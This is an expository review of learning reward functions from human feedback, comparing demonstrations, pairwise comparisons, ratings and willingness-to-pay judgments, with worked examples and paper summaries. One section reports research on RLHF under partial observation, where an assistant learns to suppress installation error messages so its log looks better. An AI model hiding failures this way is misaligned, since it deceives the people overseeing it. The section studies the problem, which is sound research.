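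This is also the best question to ask first, because the answer splits the four hypotheses into two pairs. Under H4 the person prefers B, which is worth 1 against 0.4 for the toss, and under H3 they prefer the toss, which is worth 0.9 against 0 for B. If the person chose B, comparing A with B separates H1 from H4. If they chose the toss, comparing B with C separates H2 from H3. Two answers supply all 2 bits, and no series of two-option questions could do so with fewer answers.

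Skalse and colleagues show that error-free preferences over lotteries, meaning gambles between whole courses of behaviour, determine the total reward of every course of behaviour up to a constant and a positive scale factor. The result relies on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk, which assumes that people value a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability. This assumption does not hold in some rival models of choice.

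### What disagreement reveals

A person who sometimes errs can reveal the size of a gap without any gambles. In the Bradley–Terry model, errors are more common when two options are close in reward, so the learner can estimate the gap from how often answers to the same question disagree. At β = 5, the person prefers A to B 73.1% of the time under H1 and 98.2% of the time under H2. If H1 is true, each answer in favour of B therefore adds 2.70 nats of evidence for it, and each answer in favour of A subtracts 0.295. The average is

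0.269 × 2.705 − 0.731 × 0.295 = 0.51 nats.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of β and for the coin-toss question. It also includes the figures for demonstrations from the previous section.

| β | One demonstration (nats) | A compared with B (nats) | B compared with a coin toss for A or C (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.043 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 15 |

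The first two columns nearly match because a demonstrator rarely picks C under either hypothesis, so a demonstration is effectively a choice between A and B. Both columns fall almost to zero at β = 50, when the person hardly ever prefers B under either hypothesis. The coin toss remains informative because H1 and H2 disagree about which option is better, so a more careful person's choice distinguishes them more clearly.

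To see why comparisons become uninformative when one option is much better, let Δ be the true gap in reward and p the probability that the person picks the better option. If the gap were larger by a small amount δ, the Bradley–Terry formula would change p by about βp(1 − p)δ. For any event with two outcomes, a small change ε in its probability produces a KL divergence of about ε² / 2p(1 − p). Substituting the first expression for ε gives

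KL ≈ ½ β² p(1 − p) δ².

The factor β²p(1 − p) is the Fisher information, the standard measure of how precisely one answer determines the gap. It is largest when the two options are equally good, where p = ½ and it equals β²/4. At β = 5 this maximum is 6.25, and the information falls to 4.9 at a gap of 0.2, 0.44 at 0.8 and 0.17 at 1. After 1,000 answers, the learner's estimate of the gap would typically be off by about 0.014 if the gap were 0.2 and by about 0.08 if it were 1.

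For wide gaps, p(1 − p) is close to exp(−βΔ), so the information shrinks exponentially as the gap grows. Once the person nearly always prefers the same option, the answers saturate, and the learner can tell that the gap is large but not how large. A more careful person's answers make narrow gaps easier to measure but saturate at a smaller gap. A comparison between equally good options carries a hundred times as much information about the gap at β = 50 as at β = 5, but at a gap of 0.2, a comparison at β = 50 carries only 0.11, less than a fortieth as much as at β = 5.

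Close pairs are best for measuring one gap, but the goal is usually to find out which of several hypotheses is true, so a learner should not always ask about close pairs. The expected information gain from a question is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty it would have, on average, if it knew the right hypothesis. The first uncertainty is large when the hypotheses predict different answers, and the second is small when the person finds the question easy. For the running example, this gives the following figures.

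| Question | Expected gain, error-free person (bits) | Expected gain, β = 5 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration with A, B and C available | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| A or B | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| B or C | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| A or C | 0 | 0.11 |
| B or a coin toss for A or C | 1 | 0.57 |

At β = 5, asking the person to compare B and C reveals more about their values than a demonstration, even though the question has fewer possible answers and C isn't the best option under any hypothesis. Comparing A and B reveals less because those options differ by only 0.2 under H1 and H4, so the person often picks the worse one. The advantage over demonstrations depends on β being the same in both channels, and only measurements of real people can establish whether it is.

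Wilde and colleagues use two methods to choose pairs of robot movements. One uses expected information gain. The other looks for two still-plausible reward functions for which mistaking one for the other would be the most serious error, then shows the person the best movement under each. Both methods tend to produce questions that people find easy.

### What noisy comparisons leave open

The learner cannot detect a constant added to every reward, however many noisy answers it collects. If β is unknown, it also cannot determine the overall scale of the rewards.

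A learner that doesn't know β also can't tell H1 from H2 with only one pair. A person with β = 4 and a gap of 0.2 between A and B chooses between them with the same probabilities as a person with β = 1 and a gap of 0.8. A second pair lets the learner tell H1 from H2 if β is the same for both pairs, because under H1 the person answers less consistently about A and B than about B and C, and the reverse is true under H2.

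In tasks with several steps, the remaining ambiguity depends on what the person compares. Skalse and colleagues consider unlimited Bradley–Terry answers with a known β. If the person can compare any two fragments of behaviour, including an empty fragment, the learner can work out the reward of every step that is possible in the environment. The empty fragment is worth zero by definition, so comparing a single step with it reveals that step's reward, not just a difference between rewards. If the person compares only complete courses of behaviour from the environment's starting points, the learner can work out their total rewards only up to a constant. It then cannot detect potential shaping, which moves reward between steps, if the shaping changes all the totals by the same amount. It also cannot detect any change to the rewards of steps that nobody can reach.

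Error-free comparisons of fragments leave more ambiguity than noisy ones, because they reveal only how the fragments rank. Skalse and colleagues show that this ranking never fixes the scale of the rewards, and that what else it leaves open depends on the environment. In some environments, it determines the rewards of all possible steps except for their scale. This can happen because the rewards of a fragment's steps add up, so a preference for two small rewards over one large reward limits how much larger the large one can be. In other environments, the learner may find out only how the steps rank and which have positive or negative rewards.

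The advantage of noisy answers over error-free ones depends on people's errors following the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and on the learner having enough answers to know the probability of each choice. Skalse and colleagues stress both conditions and note that many other kinds of noise would not reveal how much more people value one option than another.

If both conditions hold, comparisons of complete courses of behaviour provide all the information a learner needs to act well in the same environment. Each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in total reward. Together, these differences determine the total for every course of behaviour up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is optimal. The order of the totals alone is not enough when outcomes are uncertain, as the coin toss illustrates for H1 and H2.

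### When people see only part of what happened

The guarantee about optimal policies assumes that the person sees everything relevant to the reward. But people who judge a chatbot's answer usually haven't seen the web pages it consulted. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines how such missing information affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a reward function to people's comparisons and then train a system to score highly on it.

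In their model, the person sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and compares the options by their expected reward under that belief. A learner that assumes the person saw everything will infer how good each course of behaviour looks to the person. With unlimited comparisons, it infers this exactly, up to a constant, and the system it trains will be optimised to look good to the person.

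Lang and colleagues prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks as good as possible to the person judging it but is not truly optimal must have at least one of two faults compared with a truly optimal policy. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better and makes the person overestimate its performance by more on average. In overjustification, the policy corrects the person's underestimates but achieves less true reward.

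Two examples show how RLHF can go wrong when an assistant installs software and a person sees only the log. In the first, an installation may fail, and the assistant can suppress the error message. When the log does not mention the installation, the person can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. If the person underestimates the probability of a hidden failure, RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors. In the second, a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log, but the assistant can switch on detailed logging, which the person would rather not read. If the person is too suspicious when the log does not mention the installation, RLHF trains the assistant to produce the detailed log anyway.

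A learner that knows what the person believes on seeing each log can only partly correct for this. Suppose two outcomes produce the same log and the person considers them equally likely. If one is worth 1 and the other 0, the person values the log at 0.5, and would do the same if the two values were swapped, so no comparison of logs can tell the learner which outcome is better. More generally, Lang and colleagues prove that the learner cannot rule out any change to the total rewards that keeps every observation's expected reward the same, as long as some reward function could produce the new totals.

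Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of the software examples with simulated people. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected learner found it in three. In the fourth, it still hid errors, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppresses error messages. The theory predicted a similar ambiguity in one of the three successes, and they attribute that success to luck. But when no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the person's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred rewards.

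### How many comparisons a learner needs

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give guarantees for a finite number of answers. They assume Bradley–Terry answers with β = 1 and a reward function with d unknown weights. The learner picks the weights that make the n answers it has seen most probable. Except with a small probability α, its typical error in predicting the reward gaps of the pairs it asked about is at most

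C √((d + ln(1/α)) / (γ² n)),

where C is a fixed number. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons. The weights must sum to zero, because the constant that comparisons can't reveal would otherwise leave them undetermined. If each option has a weight of its own, a chain of comparisons must also link every option to every other.

The bound accounts for saturation through γ, which equals p(1 − p) for a pair whose rewards differ by the largest reward the model allows. If rewards can be as large as 1, γ is 0.197. If they can reach 5, γ is 0.0066, and the learner needs nearly 900 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. This is a worst-case bound, and a learner that avoids lopsided pairs may do much better.

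Predicting gaps accurately for the pairs in the data doesn't guarantee good decisions. An option that appears in only a few pairs can win them by luck, and the learner may then overrate it and choose it. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which a learner that uses the most probable weights loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons it has. On the same problem, a pessimistic learner's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This learner considers all the weights that fit the data reasonably well, gives each policy the lowest value that any of them implies, and picks the policy with the highest such value. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for problems in which the data cover the best actions well enough, no method can improve on the pessimistic learner's worst-case rate by more than a constant factor.

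Pessimism helps a learner that is limited to the comparisons it already has. If more can be collected, Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the two actions whose difference in features the earlier pairs cover least. Developers can also collect several comparisons at once by asking people to rank a list. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, using rankings split into pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that treating the pairs as separate answers still leads to the right weights, although a method that uses the probability of the whole ranking is more accurate when there is a lot of data.

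Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much reward a trained system can gain from M comparisons. In their theory, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation s, and a fraction q of responses is relevant to any given request. Training may move the system only a limited distance from its original behaviour, measured by a KL divergence of at most K. The gain in average reward is then at most

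s √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2qM)}).

The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N normally distributed rewards exceeds the average by only about s√(2 ln N). If K is not the limit and q is close to 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues prove that a well-designed set of comparisons can achieve growth of the same form, even when the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their method compares every pair in a group of responses once and scores each response by how often it wins, so individual errors largely average out, and noise changes the formula's constant factor but not its form.

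The test of the formula used a large reward model in place of people. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses, from which smaller models learned a reward function. In the noisy version, 33.6% of the labels differed from the error-free ones. For the two model sizes with reported noisy results, a curve proportional to √(ln M) still accounted for about 95 to 96% of the variation in the best reward achieved, compared with at most 78% for a curve proportional to √M. The experiment couldn't clearly distinguish √(ln M) from ln M under noise, and for the smallest model ln M fitted slightly better.

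Aouad and colleagues find that learning improves much more slowly with additional comparisons than the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues might suggest, mainly because the two papers make different assumptions about rewards. Zhu and colleagues assume that a few weights determine every reward, so each answer helps the learner judge responses it has never seen. Aouad and colleagues assume that rewards are independent, so an answer helps only with the responses in the pair and others that people compare with them. They also fix the pairs in advance, so their result does not cover a learner that chooses each pair based on earlier answers.

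## The case for scalar ratings

Scalar ratings show directly how much better one option is than another. Pairwise comparisons show this only indirectly, through choices between gambles or through how often people mistakenly pick the worse option. If someone scores A at 1, B at 0.8 and C at 0, the learner gets both the order of the options and the gaps between them. The gaps matter most when the learner can't improve everything at once and has to choose the more valuable improvement.

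### The information in one rating

Suppose an option is worth r under the true hypothesis and r′ under a rival, and its ratings have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Each hypothesis then predicts a bell curve of ratings, and the two curves have the same width but different centres. The evidence that a rating y gives for the true hypothesis is the logarithm of the ratio of their heights at y:

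ln (p(y | r) / p(y | r′)) = ((y − r′)² − (y − r)²) / 2σ².

Substituting y = r + e, where e is the error, turns the right-hand side into

((r − r′)² + 2e(r − r′)) / 2σ².

The term containing e can make a single rating misleading, but the errors average to zero, so on average only the first term remains:

KL = (r − r′)² / 2σ².

B is worth 0.8 under H1 and 0.2 under H2, so one rating of B separates them by 0.6² / 2σ² = 0.18/σ² nats. If σ is 0.2, that is 4.5 nats, and a single rating will usually take the learner past odds of 20 to 1. If σ is 0.5, it is 0.72 nats, and the learner needs about four ratings to reach those odds. The next table gives the divergence for every pair of hypotheses, in multiples of 1/σ².

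| Hypotheses | Rating A | Rating B | Rating C |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 and H2 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| H1 and H3 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| H1 and H4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| H2 and H3 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| H2 and H4 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0 |
| H3 and H4 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The four hypotheses give B four different values, so enough ratings of B alone recover the full 2 bits. Separating H1 from H4, or H2 from H3, takes the most ratings, about six at σ = 0.2. At that noise level, a single rating of B provides just over 1 bit of information in expectation, more than any comparison can.

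Ratings also don't saturate as the gap between two options widens. With 500 ratings of each option at σ = 0.2, the learner's estimate of the gap is typically off by about 0.013, whether the gap is 0.2 or 1. With 1,000 comparisons at β = 5, the error was nearly six times as large for a gap of 1 as for a gap of 0.2. Whether ratings or comparisons reveal more per answer therefore depends on the gap as well as on β and σ.

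A learner that averages many ratings does not need to know σ or the shape of the errors, as long as the errors average to zero, whereas inferring from comparisons how much better one option is than another depends on the exact form of people's errors. Skalse and colleagues also consider a learner that observes the exact total reward of every possible course of behaviour from the environment's starting points. It learns the constant that noisy comparisons of the same courses do not determine, but the other ambiguities remain.

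### Improvements that compete

Knowing how strongly someone prefers one option to another can help a learner even when it only needs to rank the options. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, give the example of someone who strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B. The learner can infer that this person prefers B to C without asking. In their simulations, response times served as a rough signal of how strong each preference was. A learner that used this signal needed 61 to 83% as much data as an ordinary Bradley–Terry learner to predict choices equally well.

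When a developer has to choose between improvements, a ranking of responses may not be enough to decide. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) makes this argument about language models. Suppose users send two prompts equally often, one asking for the safe dose of a medicine and the other for a covering letter. The developer can release either a model that gives the better answer about the dose or one that writes the better letter.

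Suppose a developer is choosing which of two models to release. The first gives the better answer to a question about a dose, and the second writes the better letter. Under one reward function, the better dose answer is worth 3 more than the other and the better letter is worth 1 more, so the developer should release the first model. Under another, the two numbers are swapped, so the developer should release the second. A person who never errs will express the same preferences under both functions. An algorithm given only these preferences must therefore choose the same model in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them. More comparisons of the same kind don't help. Choosing at random doesn't either, because the algorithm would still choose the worse model at least half the time under one of the functions.

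Whitfill and Slocum generalise this example by proving that no algorithm that uses only such comparisons can select the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of available models. These preferences are the developer's own, so the difficulty does not come from combining different people's views.

The argument holds only if the developer has to trade one improvement for another. If a third model gave both the better dose answer and the better letter, the comparisons would be enough to pick it. Whitfill and Slocum tested whether ordinary training involves such trade-offs by tracking 100 validation examples while training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

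### Which comparisons the theorem covers

The proof assumes that the person's answers depend only on which response is better, and that every question compares two responses to the same prompt.

The Bradley–Terry model violates the first assumption because it makes mistakes more common when the gap is small. At β = 1, a person would choose the better dose answer 95% of the time under the first reward function and 73% of the time under the second, and these percentages would be swapped for the letter. One answer about each prompt gives the learner 0.44 nats of evidence on average, so roughly seven answers about each would bring it to odds of 20 to 1. The theorem therefore doesn't show that noisy comparisons lack information about the size of the gap.

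Whitfill and Slocum give three reasons for not relying on this information:

- Choice frequencies saturate. People will almost always prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and they will almost always prefer accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, although the second improvement matters far more.
- Most datasets contain only one comparison of any two responses, so the learner never observes a frequency. A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling similar pairs, but the sizes it infers then depend on how well it generalises.
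- When they asked people directly for the size of each improvement, the answers did not follow the logistic distribution that they say Bradley–Terry implies. This is weak evidence, because Bradley–Terry describes how a person's choices vary for a given gap and makes no prediction about how gaps vary from one pair to another.

The economists Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) raise a more basic objection in *Time Will Tell*, which is that we can't infer anything about preferences from choice frequencies without making assumptions about the noise, and we can't test those assumptions with choices alone. Suppose x seems better to someone by 1 on 80% of occasions, and y seems better by 5 on the other 20%. The person chooses x 80% of the time, even though y is better by 0.2 on average. A Bradley–Terry learner would therefore wrongly rank x above y. If the person instead rated both options on each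 occasion, the average ratings would show that y is better.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose using response times to detect such cases. People decide faster when one option seems much better, so unusually quick choices of y would reveal the lopsided pattern. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if choices of y are not too fast compared with choices of x, people prefer the option they choose more often, whatever the shape of the noise.

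Dropping the second assumption also removes the impossibility, even for people who never err. The developer could ask whether a person would rather have the better dose answer or the better letter, and a single reply would distinguish the two reward functions. Gambles between responses to a single prompt would not help, because multiplying all the rewards for one prompt by the same positive number leaves those preferences unchanged. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of comparisons by strength of preference determines the reward function up to its zero and unit. The theorem is therefore an argument against the comparisons that developers usually collect, but other questions that ask only for an order can reveal how strong preferences are.

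### Willingness to pay

Asking people directly for the size of their preferences raises the problem of units. Whitfill and Slocum prove that adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change which model is best, but multiplying them by a constant can. Ratings therefore need the same unit for every prompt, though not the same zero. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that an ordinary five-point scale provides such a unit, since nothing guarantees that a 5 is five times as good as a 1. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) addresses a related problem with graded comparisons, in which people also say how strongly they prefer one response. Its method learns from the data how to interpret the grades, whereas earlier methods fixed the margins between them by hand.

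Whitfill and Slocum use money as the unit for ratings. Economists have long measured how much people value something by asking for their willingness to pay, the most they would pay for it. In their method, a labeller sees two responses to a prompt, picks the better one and states the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. This amount rates the gap between the two responses. If someone would pay $5 for one improvement and $1 for another, the first counts as five times as valuable, assuming that a dollar is always worth the same to them.

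The researchers collected more than 25,000 of these judgments from five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers. The prompts and responses came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and from a dataset published by Anthropic. Some labellers valued improvements in money, while others valued them relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The labellers reported that giving a number took about 6 to 10% longer than just choosing a response.

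The labellers stated payments but did not make them. Whitfill and Slocum cite experiments that found no major difference between stated and real payments, but those experiments did not involve chatbot responses. Congruence between labellers was about 67% on a small set of examples used to check agreement.

To train a reward function r on these judgments, they minimise the sum of

(r(better response) − r(worse response) − w)²,

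where w is the stated willingness to pay. They prove that, with accurate judgments covering every prompt and response, the model with the highest average reward is the one the developer prefers. In their experiments, they use a version of DPO that fits the same differences without a separate reward function. Its error in predicting held-out judgments was 56% smaller than that of ordinary DPO. Since only this version trained on willingness to pay, that doesn't make it a better guide to what people value, but it does suggest that the numbers are more than noise.

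The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. In 90% of 401 trials, training on willingness to pay favoured a model the labeller liked at least as much as the alternative, compared with 83% for training on rankings alone. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. Whitfill and Slocum report that they piloted several set-ups and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the difference may be somewhat overstated.

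In a second experiment, a reward model provided the labels instead of people. One language model was trained on the exact difference in reward between two responses, and another only on which response was better. The first ended with a 50% higher average reward, and it was already ahead after 2,000 training steps of the level the second reached after 14,000. The labels contained no errors, so the experiment measures the value of knowing exactly how much better one response is than another.

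The third experiment used the real judgments to train a full chatbot. The first four rows of the table give the percentage of held-out pairs that each method ranked as people did.

| Measure | Trained on order | Trained on willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
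| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, because training on sizes helped with important differences and did worse on matters of style. But both methods ranked the pairs barely better than chance overall, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these results. The advantage also varied with how far training let the model move from its starting point. With a looser limit, the score for all pairs was 65% with willingness to pay and 50% with order alone, but with a tighter one, both methods scored 34%.

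### One person's 7 is another's 5

Everything so far has assumed that the learner knows how a person's numbers relate to reward. But some people score generously and others harshly, and some use the whole scale while others stay near the middle. Before combining their five labellers' numbers, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's numbers by that person's standard deviation. This removes differences in how people use money as a unit, but also any real difference in how much they care.

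A simple model adds two unknown numbers for each person, a scale a and an offset b:

y = a × r + b + e.

Suppose first that a is 1 and that offsets vary between people with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation τ. For a single rating, the offset acts as additional noise, and the divergence becomes

KL = (r − r′)² / 2(σ² + τ²).

With σ = 0.2 and τ = 0.3, one rating of B separates H1 from H2 by 1.4 nats instead of 4.5. Asking the same person to rate B again averages out the noise (σ) but not that person's offset (τ), so one person's ratings of B can provide at most 0.18/τ², or 2 nats. Ratings from different people have no such limit, because their offsets average out.

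If the learner knows nothing about a person's offset, that person's ratings of B alone provide no information about B's reward. The learner also needs a rating of A from the same person, because subtracting one rating from the other cancels the offset. The expected difference is 0.2 under H1 and 0.8 under H2, with variance 2σ², so the pair of ratings provides 0.6² / (4σ²) = 0.09/σ² nats. This is half as much information as a single rating would provide if the offset were known.

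If the scale is unknown, the size of the gap between A and B is uninformative too, because a small gap on a stretched scale can look the same as a large gap on a compressed one. Rating C as well solves this problem because the ratio of B's lead over C to A's lead over C is 0.8 under H1, 0.2 under H2, −4 under H3 and 1.25 under H4, whatever a and b are. Enough ratings of all three options by one person therefore still recover the full 2 bits, but they don't show whether that person cares more about the options than someone else does.

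Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured the effect of such differences using scores from 0 to 100 that 1,394 people had given to chatbot responses. A reward model estimated r for each response, and these estimates were used to predict scores held out from the fitting. With one scale and offset for everyone, the typical error was 25.5 points. Fitting a separate scale and offset to each person reduced it to 23.7. Pulling each person's scale and offset towards the average, more strongly when there was less evidence from that person, reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.6% below the original error. Much of the remaining error may come from the reward model, so it doesn't measure how noisy people's scores were.

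The correction left the accuracy of predicted comparisons unchanged at 68.3%. This is expected when every person's scale is positive, because stretching or shifting one person's scores keeps them in the same order. Raj also found that characteristics such as age, education and politics explained almost none of the differences between people, so a learner has to estimate each person's scale from their own ratings.

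Correcting for differences in how people use numbers takes several ratings from each person, and it works only if a scale factor and an offset describe those differences. John Langford, who chaired the programme of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, reported that adjusting reviewers' scores this way was generally "significantly harmful".

### Ratings on unknown scales

People's scores contain useful information beyond their order, even if nothing is known about each person's scale. Wang and Shah (2018) prove this in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, though many researchers have concluded otherwise. They assume only that each reviewer gives better items higher scores. The reviewer's scale may otherwise take any form, even one chosen by an adversary.

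Wang and Shah's basic case has two items and two reviewers, each of whom scores one item assigned at random. Neither reviewer ranks anything, so a method that uses only rankings is no better than guessing and is right half the time. Picking the item with the higher score can be just as bad. If all items are worth between 0 and 1 and one reviewer adds 1 to every score, that reviewer's item always gets the higher score but is the better item only half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule for choosing an item from the scores can beat guessing in every case.

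A rule that involves some chance can. If the scores differ by d, the learner picks the item with the higher score with probability

½ (1 + d / (1 + d)),

and otherwise picks the other item. Any other function that rises with d and stays between 0 and 1 could replace d / (1 + d). The larger the difference between the scores, the more the learner trusts it.

Suppose two items are worth 0.8 and 0.2. The first reviewer reports true values, and the second adds 1 to them. If the first reviewer gets the better item, it scores 0.8 and the worse item scores 1.2. The worse item leads by 0.4, so the learner picks the better one with probability 0.36. If the second reviewer gets the better item, it scores 1.8 and the worse item scores 0.2. The better item leads by 1.6, so the learner picks it with probability 0.81. The two assignments are equally likely, so the learner is right 58% of the time.

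The proof generalises this example. Let f and g be the two reviewers' scales, and let x be the value of the better item and z the value of the worse one. The better item leads by f(x) − g(z) under one assignment and by g(x) − f(z) under the other. The sum of these leads is

(f(x) − f(z)) + (g(x) − g(z)),

which is positive because both reviewers score better items higher. If the worse item leads under one assignment, the better item must lead by more under the other. Since the learner trusts larger leads more, it is right more than half the time on average.

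The gain is modest. In a simulation with item values drawn evenly from 0 to 1 and one reviewer who added 1, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing, or about 45% instead of 50%. When both reviewers reported true values, it made about 25% fewer errors than guessing, although picking the higher score would have made none. The guarantee sets no minimum gain. If the second reviewer in the example added 100 instead of 1, the learner would be right only 50.003% of the time.

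Guessing is also a weak baseline, since a single comparison would show which item was better if one person could see both and never erred. The result is most useful when no one can see both items, such as when each visitor to a website sees only one of two designs. For this case, Wang and Shah apply their rule to pairs of visitors and take a majority vote, which always beats guessing. They prove that choosing the design with the higher mean or median score doesn't always beat guessing, however many visitors there are.

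Scores can also add information to rankings when each reviewer sees two items out of a longer list. Wang and Shah start with an order that agrees with all the reviewers' rankings, then use the scores to decide whether to swap neighbouring items whose order the rankings leave unsettled. If every true order is equally likely beforehand, this method recovers the complete order more often than any method based on rankings alone. In simulations with a related measure of error, the improvement shrank as the list grew. Wang and Shah exclude quick online tasks, where a person's scores may not agree with their own rankings.

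These guarantees cover only the order of the items. If scores only have to preserve the order of a person's values, the person could give A, B and C the scores 9, 7 and 1 under both H1 and H2. To learn how good B is, or which of two improvements is worth more, the learner still has to assume something about how people turn values into scores.

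## The case for combining channels

No channel is best throughout, because each stops providing new information at a different point. Suppose that whichever of the delivery robot's 1,024 routes is best, either of two others could be second-best. The learner then starts with 2,048 hypotheses, which we assume are equally likely, or 11 bits of uncertainty. An error-free demonstration identifies the best route and supplies 10 of these bits, but repeating it adds nothing. Comparing the two candidates for second place supplies the last bit, so two answers are enough. Comparisons alone would take at least 11 answers, and demonstrations of the same journey alone would never reveal which route was second-best.

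### Choosing what to ask next

Jeon and colleagues propose that the learner calculate the expected information gain from each type of feedback and request the type with the highest gain. If a type allows several questions, as comparisons do, the learner can score each question separately. After each answer, it updates its probabilities and repeats the calculation. Every gain is in bits, so the learner can compare a demonstration directly with a rating, provided it knows how noisy the person's feedback is in each channel.

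The next table applies this rule to the running example, before any feedback and after the person has demonstrated A.

| Question | Error-free, at the start (bits) | Error-free, after A (bits) | β = 5, at the start (bits) | β = 5, after A (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration with A, B and C available | 0.81 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| A or B | 0.81 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| B or C | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
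| B or a coin toss for A or C | 1 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

If the person never errs and has chosen A, another demonstration would give the learner no information, while comparing B with C would give 0.92 bits. At β = 5, the person sometimes errs, so one demonstration changes the learner's probabilities much less and leaves the ranking of the questions the same. How soon the learner should switch to another kind of question therefore depends on how reliable the person is.

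Some answers also take the person longer than others. Jeon and colleagues note that costs are easy to add to the rule but don't give a formula. One option is to divide each expected gain by the time the answer takes. Suppose that β = 5, a demonstration takes a minute, comparing B with C takes ten seconds and rating B takes five seconds. Suppose the rating has a σ of 0.5, so that it yields 0.37 bits. For every ten seconds, the rating then supplies 0.74 bits, the comparison 0.61 and the demonstration 0.075. The learner should ask for the rating, although the comparison yields more per answer.

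Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, subtract the time a question takes instead of dividing by it. This requires converting time into bits. If each second counts as 0.02 bits, the comparison scores 0.61 − 0.20 = 0.41 and the rating 0.37 − 0.10 = 0.27, so the learner should now ask for the comparison. Dividing suits a learner that has a fixed amount of the person's time to fill, while subtracting suits one that is free to stop, because a negative result means that the question isn't worth asking.

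Bıyık and colleagues prove that the learner should stop asking questions once the best one available has a negative value. Because answers partly repeat one another, the total value of a series of questions can't exceed the value of the best single question multiplied by the number of questions, so if that question has a negative value, the series does too.

This holds for a series of questions that the learner fixes in advance, but not always for one that it adapts to the answers. Suppose a person choosing a gift cares only about its colour, red or blue, or only about its size, large or small, and the four possible preferences are equally likely. Asking whether they would rather choose the colour or the size yields 1 bit, with a penalty of 1.1 bits for asking. Asking "red or blue?" yields only half a bit, because someone who cares only about size will answer at random, and the penalty is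 0.6 bits. The same figures apply to "large or small?". Each question has a net value of −0.1 bits, so the learner stops under the rule. But if it asks which feature matters and then asks about that feature, it gains 2 bits for a total penalty of 1.7, a net value of 0.3 bits.

### Demonstrations before comparisons

Jeon and colleagues tested the choice between demonstrations and comparisons in eight gridworlds, each 25 by 25 cells. The reward for entering a cell was a weighted sum of the red, green and blue in its colour, and the learner had to infer the three weights. It could ask about any of ten start and goal pairs in each of four grids, and they used the other four grids to test what it had inferred. They ran the experiment with 50 true reward functions and allowed ten questions each time.

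Demonstrations quickly narrowed the set of possible weights but then stalled, while comparisons took longer and narrowed it further. A learner that could request either type ended with a smaller set of weights than demonstrations alone had left, and its reward function led to better paths in the test grids. It needed fewer questions to get there than the learner that used only comparisons. Requesting demonstrations first and comparisons afterward worked best.

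The people in this experiment were simulated, and the learner treated every answer as error-free, using it to rule out some weights permanently. That assumption partly explains why demonstrations stalled, since a noisy demonstrator's mistakes would have kept supplying information. The learner chose the question it predicted would leave the smallest set of weights, rather than the one with the highest expected information gain. It judged demonstrations by the average size of the remaining set and comparisons by the worst case, which slightly favours demonstrations unless the available comparisons split the set evenly.

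Jeon and colleagues' robot-arm case study combines three signals. The first, a hand-written reward function, ruled out many of the 1,371 possible weightings but left some that produced the wrong movement in new environments. The second, an improved path, showed that staying close to the table mattered less than efficiency. The third was a comparison between two paths. After all three, every remaining weighting produced the right movement in all four environments. This is only one example, and the researchers derived the feedback from a known reward function.

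Bıyık and colleagues prove more generally that collecting demonstrations before choosing comparisons yields at least as much information as the reverse order. The learner can use what it learns from demonstrations to choose better comparisons, but asking for comparisons first wouldn't change what the person demonstrates.

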